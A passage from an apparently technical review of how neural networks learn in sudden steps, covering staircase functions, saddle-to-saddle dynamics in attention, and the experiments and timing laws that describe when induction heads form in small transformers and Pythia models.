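In the linear example, learning the strongest pattern does not help the network learn the others. The order of the drops depends only on the patterns' strengths and the starting weights. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions whose simpler parts help a network find the more complex ones.

The inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_d are each +1 or −1 at random. A function has the staircase property if its longer products extend shorter ones that it also contains. A small example is

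f = x₁ + x₁x₂

Suppose a neuron computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c), where σ is a non-linear function and c is a constant. The push that gradient descent gives to w₂ is proportional to the average of

(f − prediction) · σ′ · x₂

where σ′ is the slope of σ at the neuron's current input. At the start, the weights and the prediction are close to zero and σ′ is nearly constant. Since x₂² = 1, the product f·x₂ equals x₁x₂ + x₁, which averages to zero, so there is no push on w₂. But f·x₁ equals 1 + x₂, which averages to 1. The network therefore learns to use x₁ first.

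Once w₁ has grown, the slope σ′ depends on x₁. As x₁ has only two possible values, the slope can take the form c₀ + c₁x₁. The part of f that the network still gets wrong is x₁x₂, and the push on w₂ is now proportional to the average of

x₁x₂ · (c₀ + c₁x₁) · x₂ = c₀x₁ + c₁

This average is c₁, which is not zero for a typical non-linear neuron, so the network can learn x₁x₂ once it has learned x₁. The induction circuit has a similar dependence, because an induction head can only use a record that an earlier head has written.

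Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how many new variables a network has to find at once to learn a function. They order the function's products so that the largest number of new variables any product adds is as small as possible. That number is the function's leap. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 1, because each product adds one variable. The single product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 4, because the network has to find all four variables together.

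Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as d^(leap − 1), with a minimum of d. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the full staircase would take on the order of 100 steps and the single product a million. By this estimate, x₁x₂ alone also needs only about d steps, so including shorter products makes a large difference only when the longest product has at least three variables.

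In one experiment, a network of 300 neurons learned a sum of four products with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each including all the variables of the one before. The test error fell in a staircase. According to the theory, the four stages take on the order of d, d³, d³ and d⁴ training steps, so the longest plateaus come before the network learns the products that add the most variables.

The proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified procedure that trains the layers separately, and it establishes the saddle-to-saddle path only when successive leaps get larger. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a stronger result for functions with a leap of 1, showing that this structure is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn in a number of steps proportional to d.

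### Attention heads that grow one direction at a time

Attention also multiplies key weights by query weights, and value weights by output weights. A head with small weights therefore has an even smaller effect on the model's output. This makes plateaus plausible in transformers too.

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin et al., 2023) proves a version of this for transformers with diagonal attention matrices, where only the attention weights are trained. If the initial weights have size α, each plateau lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/α). During the plateau, every inactive weight grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate, until one becomes large enough to affect the loss noticeably. The loss then drops in a time that does not depend on α. At each stage, the rank of at most one head's key-query or value-output matrix increases, and only by one.

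They then trained ordinary vision transformers on images and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, without the restrictions of the proof. They subtracted the initial weights from the current ones and found that the rank of the difference rose gradually and stayed low. Smaller initial weights made the effect stronger. This supports the idea that attention adds directions over time, but it is not evidence of a loss staircase, because the rank measure is continuous, is averaged over all the heads in a layer, and rises gradually where the theory predicts separate jumps.

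In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) calculated the height of every step for a simplified model that learns in context. Each sequence contains example pairs (x, y) that follow a linear rule, then a new x for which the model must predict y. The rule changes with every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The model is one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the normalisation in the usual attention formula.

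Many theoretical studies merge each head's key and query matrices into a single matrix. The loss then has one plateau and one drop, after which the model can do the whole regression. Real transformers keep the two matrices separate. When Zhang and colleagues also kept them separate and gave each matrix rank one, the loss had as many drops as x had dimensions. At each drop, one head aligned with a new direction in the data, starting with the direction in which the inputs vary most.

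In a four-dimensional example, the variances along the directions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With very long contexts, the loss would fall from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so each drop would equal one variance. With the simulation's 31 examples per context, the formula gives levels of about 1, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and the simulated plateaus matched these well. At each plateau, the model performs regression using only the directions it has learned so far.

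The plateaus depend more on the initial weights here than in the two-weight network. A new head's value weight v at first grows approximately as

dv/dt = λ²v²

where λ is the variance along its direction. Starting from v₀, it takes about 1/(λ²v₀) to become large. Halving the starting weight thus doubles the wait, whereas in the two-weight network it only adds a fixed delay. The difference arises because a head multiplies three small weights, one each from the key, query and value.

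In ordinary attention, the keys and queries may also start to grow later than other weights. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses training from small initial weights and finds that the keys and queries stay small throughout the first stage, while other weights quickly align along one direction. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) finds that the keys and queries become active only in a second stage. A model could therefore improve before it has learned which parts of the text to attend to.

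### One theory for several architectures

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a common explanation for these staircases. It describes a layer as a sum of units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. A wide network can behave like a narrower one if, for example, two of its units have the same weights or one has zero weights. Identical units receive identical updates, so gradient descent alone never separates them. The narrower network's best solution is also a point where the wider network's gradient is zero, usually a saddle.

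In practice, random initial weights are never exactly identical or zero. A network can approach a solution that uses one unit, stay near it while small differences grow, and then move towards a solution that uses two. This produces a staircase only if the initial weights are close to those of an effectively narrower network that cannot yet solve the task, and if the network adds only one or a few effective units each time it leaves a saddle.

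Zhang, Saxe and Latham find that the data separate the steps in linear networks, because stronger patterns grow faster in all units. In linear attention, the random initial weights can separate them, because the head that starts ahead grows disproportionately fast. They confirmed two consequences in simulations. Giving all patterns the same strength removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Adding units shortened the plateaus in linear attention and had little effect in linear networks.

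In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) saw a similar process in a one-block transformer with ordinary softmax attention. In their artificial sequences, each token depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four with different amounts of influence. After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had shifted to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

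The heads thus compete for the same pattern before they specialise. When Yüksel and colleagues made the groups equally influential, the model learned them in two stages instead of three, first one group and then the other two together. When the heads started with identical attention weights, they never separated and the model learned only one group. The proof covers a simplified regression task, but these experiments show that such stages do not require linear attention.

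### How far the calculations reach

Nearly all of these results depend on small initial weights. Zhang, Singh and colleagues varied the initial scale and found that larger weights shortened the plateaus until the loss decayed exponentially. Intermediate weights produced a mixture of the two shapes, which they compare to the curves of Olsson and colleagues. The induction bump also interrupts a loss that is already falling, but many processes could produce a bend like that, so its shape is weak evidence that a saddle caused it. If a saddle did cause it, smaller initial weights should delay the bump.

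Zhang, Saxe and Latham also obtained staircases from large initial weights that used only a few independent directions. Even with small initial weights, a two-layer tanh network probably has no saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. It behaves like a linear network at first, but its later path does not lead to the solution of a narrower network. The close match that Saxe and colleagues found for tanh in 2013 therefore seems to have been specific to their task.

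The 2026 theory is also incomplete for deep networks, because it identifies saddles in them but analyses the movement between saddles only for two layers. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies deeper non-linear networks but focuses on the escape from the first saddle. It is not known which layers of a many-layer transformer would add a unit at each step. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that the link between these dynamics and attention-head specialisation is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

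The optimiser can also change the result. Most of the proofs assume gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but developers usually train transformers with methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with Adam and still saw a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. But *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions, makes linear attention learn all its heads at the same time, which removes the staircase even with the same data and architecture.

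### Is each step a new capability?

In these networks, the connection between internal change and loss is unusually clear, because the equations show that the growth of a newly active direction or unit causes the drop. This doesn't establish whether the network has gained a capability.

The number of drops in the loss is a poor measure of how much a network has learned. Zhang, Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with eight-dimensional inputs by changing only the rank of the key and query matrices. The loss had eight plateaus at rank one, four clear ones at rank two and two at rank four, although the model learned the same eight directions each time. Heads of higher rank use one value weight for several directions, so once that weight has grown, the model learns the rest of those directions with little or no delay.

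The steps also differ in what the model learns. At the first drop, the linear-attention model begins to use the examples in its context, which could reasonably count as a new capability. At later drops, it adds directions that make the same regression more accurate. With Abbe and colleagues' staircase functions, the network learns at each drop to use a combination of variables that it could not use before, which is closer to one ability building on another.

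Learning a direction in a regression problem is still very different from forming an induction head. An induction head performs a recognisable operation on almost any text, while the direction may have no meaning apart from its variance. The calculations show that a network can learn in sudden steps without any outside trigger, but not that every sudden step in a larger model is the formation of a circuit like the induction circuit.

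## Induction heads grown in a small controlled task

The calculations for simple networks do not cover a complete induction circuit. But researchers can train a small network until it forms one, then repeat the training with parts of the circuit already in place. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), using a transformer that takes about seven minutes to train on a laptop.

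### The task and the plateau

Each training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. In the sequence A 3 B 1 A, for example, the right answer is 3. There are 50 characters and five labels. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising that A goes with 3 does not help. The network has to find the earlier A and copy the label after it. It has two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and only its prediction of the last label counts towards the loss.

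Guessing among all five labels would give an accuracy of 20% and a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The network soon learns to give about equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, which raises the accuracy to 50% and lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The loss then plateaus before suddenly falling almost to zero, with an accuracy of 99.99%. The network also does well on characters and pairs of labels that it never saw in training, so it has learned a general method.

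Singh and colleagues measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. These strengths rise during the loss drop. Olsson and colleagues found the same timing in language models, but in this task the drop follows a real plateau.

### Eight heads where one is enough

All eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest one from the trained network lowered accuracy to around 98%, while removing any other single head had almost no effect. Judged by these removals alone, none of the heads seems to matter much.

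Singh and colleagues then switched off every second-layer head except one. The strongest head reached 98% by itself, and one of the others reached 75%. Heads with more induction strength generally did better alone. The heads' contributions add up, and the seven weaker heads together can replace the strongest.

The first layer is redundant too. Each of its three previous-token heads is enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The other five first-layer heads mostly help the second layer copy labels. When the team removed these five but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%.

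This redundancy makes a null result hard to interpret when researchers ablate heads one at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, but a large effect is still informative.

To test whether the extra heads mattered during training, Singh and colleagues trained the network again with only one of its eight second-layer heads active from the start, and repeated this for each head. Every version learned the task, but the loss dropped later than in the full network, so the extra heads speed up learning even though the task doesn't require them.

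### Supplying parts of the circuit from the start

The study's main method is clamping. Throughout training, Singh and colleagues fixed some of the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input, at the values a perfect circuit would produce. Gradient descent trained the rest of the network as usual.

Copying in trained weights would be simpler, but networks that start from different random weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. A network's second layer learned much more slowly with a trained first layer from a different starting point than with one trained from the network's own starting point.

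They clamped three parts of the circuit in a network with one active second-layer head:

- The previous-token part records at each position which token came before it. To supply it, they computed the second layer's attention as if every position already held a perfect record.
- The matching part directs the induction head to the right place. To supply it together with the previous-token part, they fixed the head's attention entirely on the correct label, which is the 3 in A 3 B 1 A.
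- The copying part turns the attended label into a prediction. To supply it, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output scores.

| Supplied from the start | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Only the attention to the previous token | The rest of the circuit | Similar shape |
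| Previous-token part | Matching and copying | Drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying part | Previous-token part and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token and copying parts | Matching | Closer to an exponential decay |
| Previous-token and matching parts | Copying | Smooth exponential decay |

So the plateau shrinks when one part is in place and essentially disappears when only one part is left to learn. Making a first-layer head attend to the previous token is not enough, because the network still has to write that token into the residual stream in a form the induction head can use. The role of copying is more surprising, since earlier work focused on matching and often treated copying as easy.

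The team also varied the strength of the clamp. The loss decayed exponentially when they fixed the head's attention entirely on the correct label. The decay slowed as they moved the attention towards an even split between the two labels, and eventually the plateau and sudden drop came back. This graded response would be hard to explain if the circuit and the drop merely shared a cause.

This is much stronger evidence than two curves changing at the same time. It also goes further than the smeared-key experiment of Olsson and colleagues, which made induction easier but could not separate the parts of the circuit. The main results held across five random initialisations.

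However, some clamps also make the task easier in other ways. The previous-token clamp keeps each record separate from the token at that position, whereas an ordinary network adds the two together. The copying clamp rules out the three labels that are not in the sequence, which an unclamped network has to learn to do. No clamp leaves only the previous-token part to learn, so the claim that this part would also develop smoothly by itself is an inference.

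### Why the drop is sudden

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a model in which the three parts multiply one another. They use a vector for each part, but single numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the network needs abc = 1 and its loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001. Supplying c = 1 raises the rate to about 0.01. Supplying b = 1 as well raises it to about 1.

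| Parts left to learn | Time until abc reaches ½ |
|---|---|
| Three | 99 |
| Two | 4.6 |
| One | 0.7 |

As in the S-curves of linear networks, each part speeds up the growth of the others, but the plateau is much longer with three factors than with two. The team prove that the point where all three parts are zero is a saddle point, and suspect that the real network's plateau is also near a saddle point.

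The model also explains why the parts are hard to identify by watching ordinary training. Singh and colleagues took saved snapshots of an unclamped run, gave the induction head perfect attention in each one, and measured the loss. The resulting curve is meant to isolate the copying part, but it still drops suddenly. When they instead supplied perfect attention throughout training, copying developed smoothly. In the unclamped run, copying was delayed until the other parts developed, and the curve reflects that delay.

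### A version with three parameters

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reached a similar explanation by simplifying the network instead of clamping it. The transformer has two layers with one head each, followed by a classifier that predicts the label. Each sequence contains eight labeled items, with labels drawn from a set of 32. Accuracy first rises slowly as the network learns to pick one of the eight labels in the sequence, then jumps to nearly 100% as the induction head forms.

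Reddy replaced the two attention layers with formulas that have only two adjustable numbers, one for attention to the previous token (β) and one for matching (α). The abrupt transition remained. A further simplification replaces the classifier with a third number, ξ, which measures how well it recognises the labels it receives. With N labels in the sequence out of M in total, the loss is

L = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

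z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = αe^β/(e^β + N)

Inside the logarithm, the 1 stands for the correct label, the second term for the wrong labels in the sequence, and the third for labels that are not in the sequence. At the start, α, β and ξ are all zero and the loss is ln M. Increasing ξ alone removes the third term but leaves the second unchanged, so the loss can fall no further than ln N. In the task of Singh and colleagues, M = 5 and N = 2, so ln M is 1.61 nats, the loss from guessing among all five labels, and ln N is 0.69 nats, the height of the plateau.

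The formula also shows the same dependence between parts as the clamping experiments. The initial push on α is proportional to ξ, and the push on β is proportional to both α and ξ. In Reddy's simulations, ξ grows slowly until the loss reaches a cliff, where α and β grow rapidly.

If every label appears in every sequence (M = N), the model gains nothing from first learning which labels are present. The initial gradient on ξ disappears, and the starting point becomes a saddle. In this setting, only two of six runs learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The early guessing strategy thus helps by training an output stage that the induction head later needs. Reddy cautions that larger models may use other mechanisms, and that the common design of sharing token vectors between input and output might make this slow phase unnecessary.

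*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives nearly the same three quantities from gradient descent in a simplified transformer. The proof assumes zero initial weights, lets only these three change, and shows that they always become large in the same order. The output weight comes first, because even an untrained attention layer returns an average that includes the correct label. Matching comes next, because each label already contains a little information about the item before it. Attention to the previous token comes last.

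This is the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. This formation order may not hold for natural text, where knowing the previous token also helps with other predictions, and where Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token heads form first.

### The same drop with random vectors

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, removed characters and labels. Their model receives a series of random vectors, followed by a query correlated with one of them. It must predict the vector that came after this match, up to a fixed transformation and some noise. All the vectors have the same distribution, so only the correlation with the query identifies the match.

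In a two-layer model with the Llama 3 architecture, the loss plateaus, drops, and plateaus again, and the scores for previous-token and induction heads rise exactly when the loss drops. At step 120, before the drop, no head stands out. By step 200, the first-layer heads attend to the previous vector and the second-layer heads attend to the vector after the match. Uniform attention over eight vectors would give a previous-token score of about 0.34 and an induction score of about 0.13, and both scores rise to nearly 1.

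Gonon and colleagues repeated this using the GPT-2 architecture with up to 32 layers and various context lengths and vector sizes. On harder versions of the task, the drop came later and was more gradual, but every model that solved the task had high scores for both types of head. One-layer models never solved it, even though some of their scores rose.

The circuit also transfers to another task. The team froze the internal layers of a trained model and gave it new input and output layers for the character task of Singh and colleagues. The modified model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a model trained on the characters from scratch needed.

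These experiments show that the pattern is robust, but they cannot show that it occurs in language models, because the task rewards only matching and copying. The loss cannot fall far until the model can do both, and little is left to learn afterward, so the drop has to coincide with the circuit's formation. The same is true of Singh and colleagues' task once the network has narrowed its guesses to two labels. The task does not guarantee that the circuit will form suddenly after a long delay, so clamping adds information by explaining why it does.

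A model trained on natural text can lower its loss in many other ways while its induction circuit is still incomplete. This could be why the induction bump interrupts a falling curve instead of following a plateau.

### When the task allows another strategy

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) changed the character task by keeping each character's label the same throughout training, so the network could now either copy the label from the sequence or remember it. At first it copied. Later it switched to a mixed strategy, in which it remembered the character's label and looked for it in the sequence.

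During this switch, the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, while the second-layer heads hardly changed. The same second-layer heads can thus serve two different strategies, so finding them in a network does not by itself show that the network is performing induction.

Singh and colleagues then trained a new network on randomly changing labels, which it could predict only by copying. When the task used 12,800 types of character instead of 50, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it the second-layer and output weights of the network that had switched to the mixed strategy. Weights from a network trained only on the mixed strategy also worked, but only if taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into its training. Later weights had probably become too specialised.

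## What determines when induction heads form

The experiments on small tasks explain why an induction circuit forms suddenly, but not when it will form in a model trained on ordinary text. Aoyama and colleagues trained many small language models with different settings and derived a formula that predicts, before training begins, when the circuit will start to form.

### Shifting the onset and changing the slope

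Most of the models are versions of GPT-2 with 50 million parameters and only two layers of eight heads. Each trained on a billion tokens of English web text, and the team saved 30 checkpoints along the way. They varied three things:

- The batch size B, from 4 to 512, is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights.
- The context size C, from 4 to 2,048, is the number of tokens in each sequence.
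- The repetition rate is the share of sequences in which some pair of neighbouring tokens occurs more than once.

At each checkpoint, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. This score stays low at first, then rises steeply and levels off. They fitted three connected straight lines to the curve and defined the onset as the point where the first two lines meet. This is when the score starts to rise, and the heads are fully formed only later.

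A training setting can shift the onset, or it can change how steeply the score rises afterwards, which the team call slanting.

| Change | Onset, counted in updates | Slope after the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Earlier | No clear effect |
| Larger context | Earlier | Steeper |
| More repetition | No clear effect | Steeper |

No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the onset depends on the number of tokens per update, and the slope on how often repeated pairs occur. A longer context increases both. More repetition tended to go with an earlier onset, though not significantly (p = 0.12), so the evidence that repetition does not affect the onset is rather weak.

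### The timing law

The number of updates before the onset is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Each update uses B·C tokens, so the number of tokens before the onset is

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where e^13.26 is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. Small batches thus produce induction heads after the least text, and large batches after the fewest updates.

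Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models, including the two-layer models, versions of GPT-2 with 12 and 24 layers, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. When they fitted the formula to 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

Model size had no detectable effect. When the team added it to the formula, its exponent was −0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.125). This rules out a large effect but not a moderate one, since a model 100 times as large could still need 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates. Extra heads did speed up learning in the character task of Singh and colleagues. Perhaps that benefit runs out once a model has enough heads, which would explain why larger models were not detectably faster here.

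A correlation can be very high across such a wide range of settings even if individual predictions are somewhat inaccurate. For six of the settings, the team trained three models from different random starting weights. The table compares the average onset for each setting with the formula's prediction.

| Batch size | Context size | Observed updates | Observed tokens | Tokens from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
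| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 407 million |

Runs with the same settings typically differed by 2% to 16%, so noise alone doesn't explain the largest errors. The reduction in updates also seems to level off. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the number of updates by only 11% instead of 35%, and increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16% instead of 40%.

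Models that form induction heads earlier don't necessarily reach a lower final loss. With a context of 1,024 tokens, a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss, even though larger batches produced induction heads after fewer updates.

### Checking the law against Pythia and the 2022 models

For the Pythia models, which have a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, the formula puts the onset at about 0.8 billion tokens, or near step 400. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads later, soon after 2 billion tokens, in most Pythia models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) places the emergence window of the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, around steps 1,400 to 1,500, or 3 billion tokens. At least part of the difference comes from how formation is defined, since the formula dates the start of the rise.

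Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, so each batch held about 128 sequences. The formula gives an onset of about 0.4 billion tokens for that setup, but the reported change occurred between 1 and 3 billion. Several factors could explain the gap.

The definition of the onset probably matters here too, but 0.4 billion tokens is early even compared with the start of the reported window. The 2022 models' context is also four times as long as any in the fit, and the savings from longer contexts were already shrinking. If lengthening the context beyond 1,024 tokens saved no updates at all, the onset would stay at the 970 updates observed for a batch of 128, which is 1.0 billion tokens in the 2022 models.

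Warm-up could produce a delay of the same size. It lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens in the small 2022 models, so at 0.4 billion the learning rate was about a quarter of its full value. If progress towards an induction head is proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far, warm-up would move the onset from 0.4 to about 1.1 billion tokens. By this rough estimate, either warm-up or the long context could explain most of the gap.

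The timing law could also be used to test whether induction heads cause the induction bump. If they do, changing the batch size or context size should shift the bump along with when the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues did not track the bump.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) predicts when induction heads form from the earlier appearance of the previous-token head in the same run. With its constants fitted on five Pythia models, the method predicted the onset of induction in six others, each to within 25% of the observed value, with a median error of 5%. It could capture differences between models with the same batch and context size, which the formula of Aoyama and colleagues cannot, but it can make a prediction only once training is under way. The paper also challenges a claim by Baherwani and colleagues that the timing depends on the random starting weights.

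### How much repetition is enough

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens tend to recur. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

In the text "Maria Lopez met Ann and Maria Lopez thanked Ann warmly", with one token per word, three of the ten tokens are repeats (the second "Maria", "Lopez" and "Ann"), so the frequency is 0.3. Only "Maria" is followed by the same token both times, so the reliability is 1/3.

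To vary the two numbers independently, the team generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text and trained 60 models on different combinations. Induction heads formed only above a boundary of approximately

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5. The curve is approximate, since heads did form at a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3.

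Reliability matters more than frequency. Whether frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9 or the reverse, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, but induction heads formed only when reliability was 0.9. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a model that copied the earlier continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. In the web text used for the main experiments, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 did form induction heads. One likely reason is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all tokens, while in real text some tokens, such as the parts of a name, repeat far more reliably than the average over all tokens suggests.

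Repetition alone is not sufficient either. In another experiment, the team generated text from artificial languages. When the language had no dependence between neighbouring words, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some other measures did show induction-like behaviour in this case, and the team could not explain why. Close to the boundary, induction heads formed only in a language that had word categories and a few very common words alongside many rare ones, as natural languages do.

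### Which passages contribute most

Chen and colleagues tested the role of repetition in real training text. They estimated how much each passage contributed to the induction heads of four small Pythia models, then retrained the models with the most influential passages, at most 10% of the data, either removed or duplicated. Removing them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form faster. Doing the same to random passages had almost no effect.

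Many of the most influential passages were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The models ended up with similar induction scores whether the team removed or duplicated these passages, so the changes affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that repetition affects the slope.

The influential passages were spread evenly throughout training, and passages from earlier or later stages worked just as well when the team moved them into the emergence window. Induction scores kept rising even when the model learned from only 5% of the passages in that window. These results are good evidence that no particular stretch of text triggers the change. Other researchers have altered induction heads by reweighting the training data or masking tokens that a model could copy.

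### Why a longer context can also cause a delay

In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, induction heads start to form after fewer updates when the context is longer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves that a longer context delays formation in its simplified transformer. The model sees N pairs of items and labels and has to give the label of one item, and the time until an induction head forms grows as N².

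The matching weight takes on the order of N² units of time to develop because attention starts out uniform. The correct label initially makes up only about 1/N of what the second layer reads, so the output weight learns at a rate proportional to 1/N. The matching weight also depends on a signal from the first layer, which is itself diluted by a factor of about N, so it learns at a rate proportional to 1/N².

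Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a similar effect in an even simpler task. The input is a series of T random vectors with d dimensions, and the correct output depends only on the last one. The model has to learn both where to attend and what to do with the vector it finds there. Let w measure how well it has learned the second part, and let a be the extra attention score of the relevant vector. Early in training,

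dw/dt ≈ (1 + a)/(T√d)

da/dt ≈ w/(T√d)

As with the parts of the circuit in the clamping experiments, w and a speed each other up. The relevant vector gets 1/T of the attention at first, and the length of the plateau before the drop is roughly proportional to T√d. If the relevant vector appears k times in the input, it starts with k times as much attention and the plateau is 1/k as long.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers to recall the value paired with a given key. The time needed to reach 5% accuracy grew as

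V^0.79 · N^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens and N the number of pairs. The exponent of 2.25 is close to the theoretical N². They suggest that it is so high because two attention layers have to become selective together, and each adds to the exponent.

These results need not conflict with the timing law, because a longer context has different effects in the two settings. In the recall tasks, each sequence has only one answer to predict regardless of length, so extra pairs only add distractors. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a longer sequence provides more training signal per update. It also contains more repetition. As sequences in the web text grow from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the frequency rises from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07 to 0.14. The N² proof also assumes that every update averages over all possible sequences, so a larger batch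 could not help under that assumption.

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits eventually run out while retrieval keeps getting harder. In some of their runs with very long contexts, the onset came later again. They offer this only as a plausible explanation, but if it is right, the formula is unreliable for the much longer contexts of current models.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that repeating the relevant key within a sequence made recall emerge up to four times as fast, and that using certain keys more often across the training data made it emerge up to twice as fast. Too much repetition within a sequence led the model to choose the most frequent value, a shortcut that fails when nothing repeats. The researchers measured the time taken to reach a fixed accuracy, which gets shorter if learning starts earlier or proceeds faster. The speed-up therefore does not contradict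 the finding that repetition mainly changes the slope.

### Public models with early enough checkpoints

Researchers who cannot train their own models need public checkpoints from before and during the period when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available model family with early enough checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) lists the earliest public checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters.

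| Model | First checkpoint after the start of training |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens |

Even Pythia's checkpoints are widely spaced around the predicted onset, which falls between steps 256 and 512, or about 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens. The next checkpoint is at step 1,000. The onset that Aoyama and colleagues calculated for Pythia therefore depends on linear interpolation between these checkpoints.

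Aoyama and colleagues assumed that OLMo's first checkpoint comes after the change. But Xu dates the induction circuit in OLMo 1B to 23 billion tokens, although Xu also examined checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion. Xu's threshold is strict: a head must give the correct token at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other token. Weaker induction heads may therefore have existed earlier. If they did not, the timing law is wrong by more than a factor of ten for this model. In OLMoE, the circuit was already present at the first checkpoint, which shows only that it formed within the first 20 billion tokens.

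Xu also found that the heads in the circuit change during training. Only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training were in it at both times. A model's final induction heads may therefore have formed long after the onset.

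## Whether induction heads carry in-context learning in larger models

Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads carry in-context learning in large models, and they measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Other researchers have since extended the idea to few-shot learning.

To test the idea, some later studies removed heads from trained models and measured few-shot accuracy. Others changed the training to reward copying less and checked whether few-shot ability still developed.

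### Removing induction heads from models with billions of parameters

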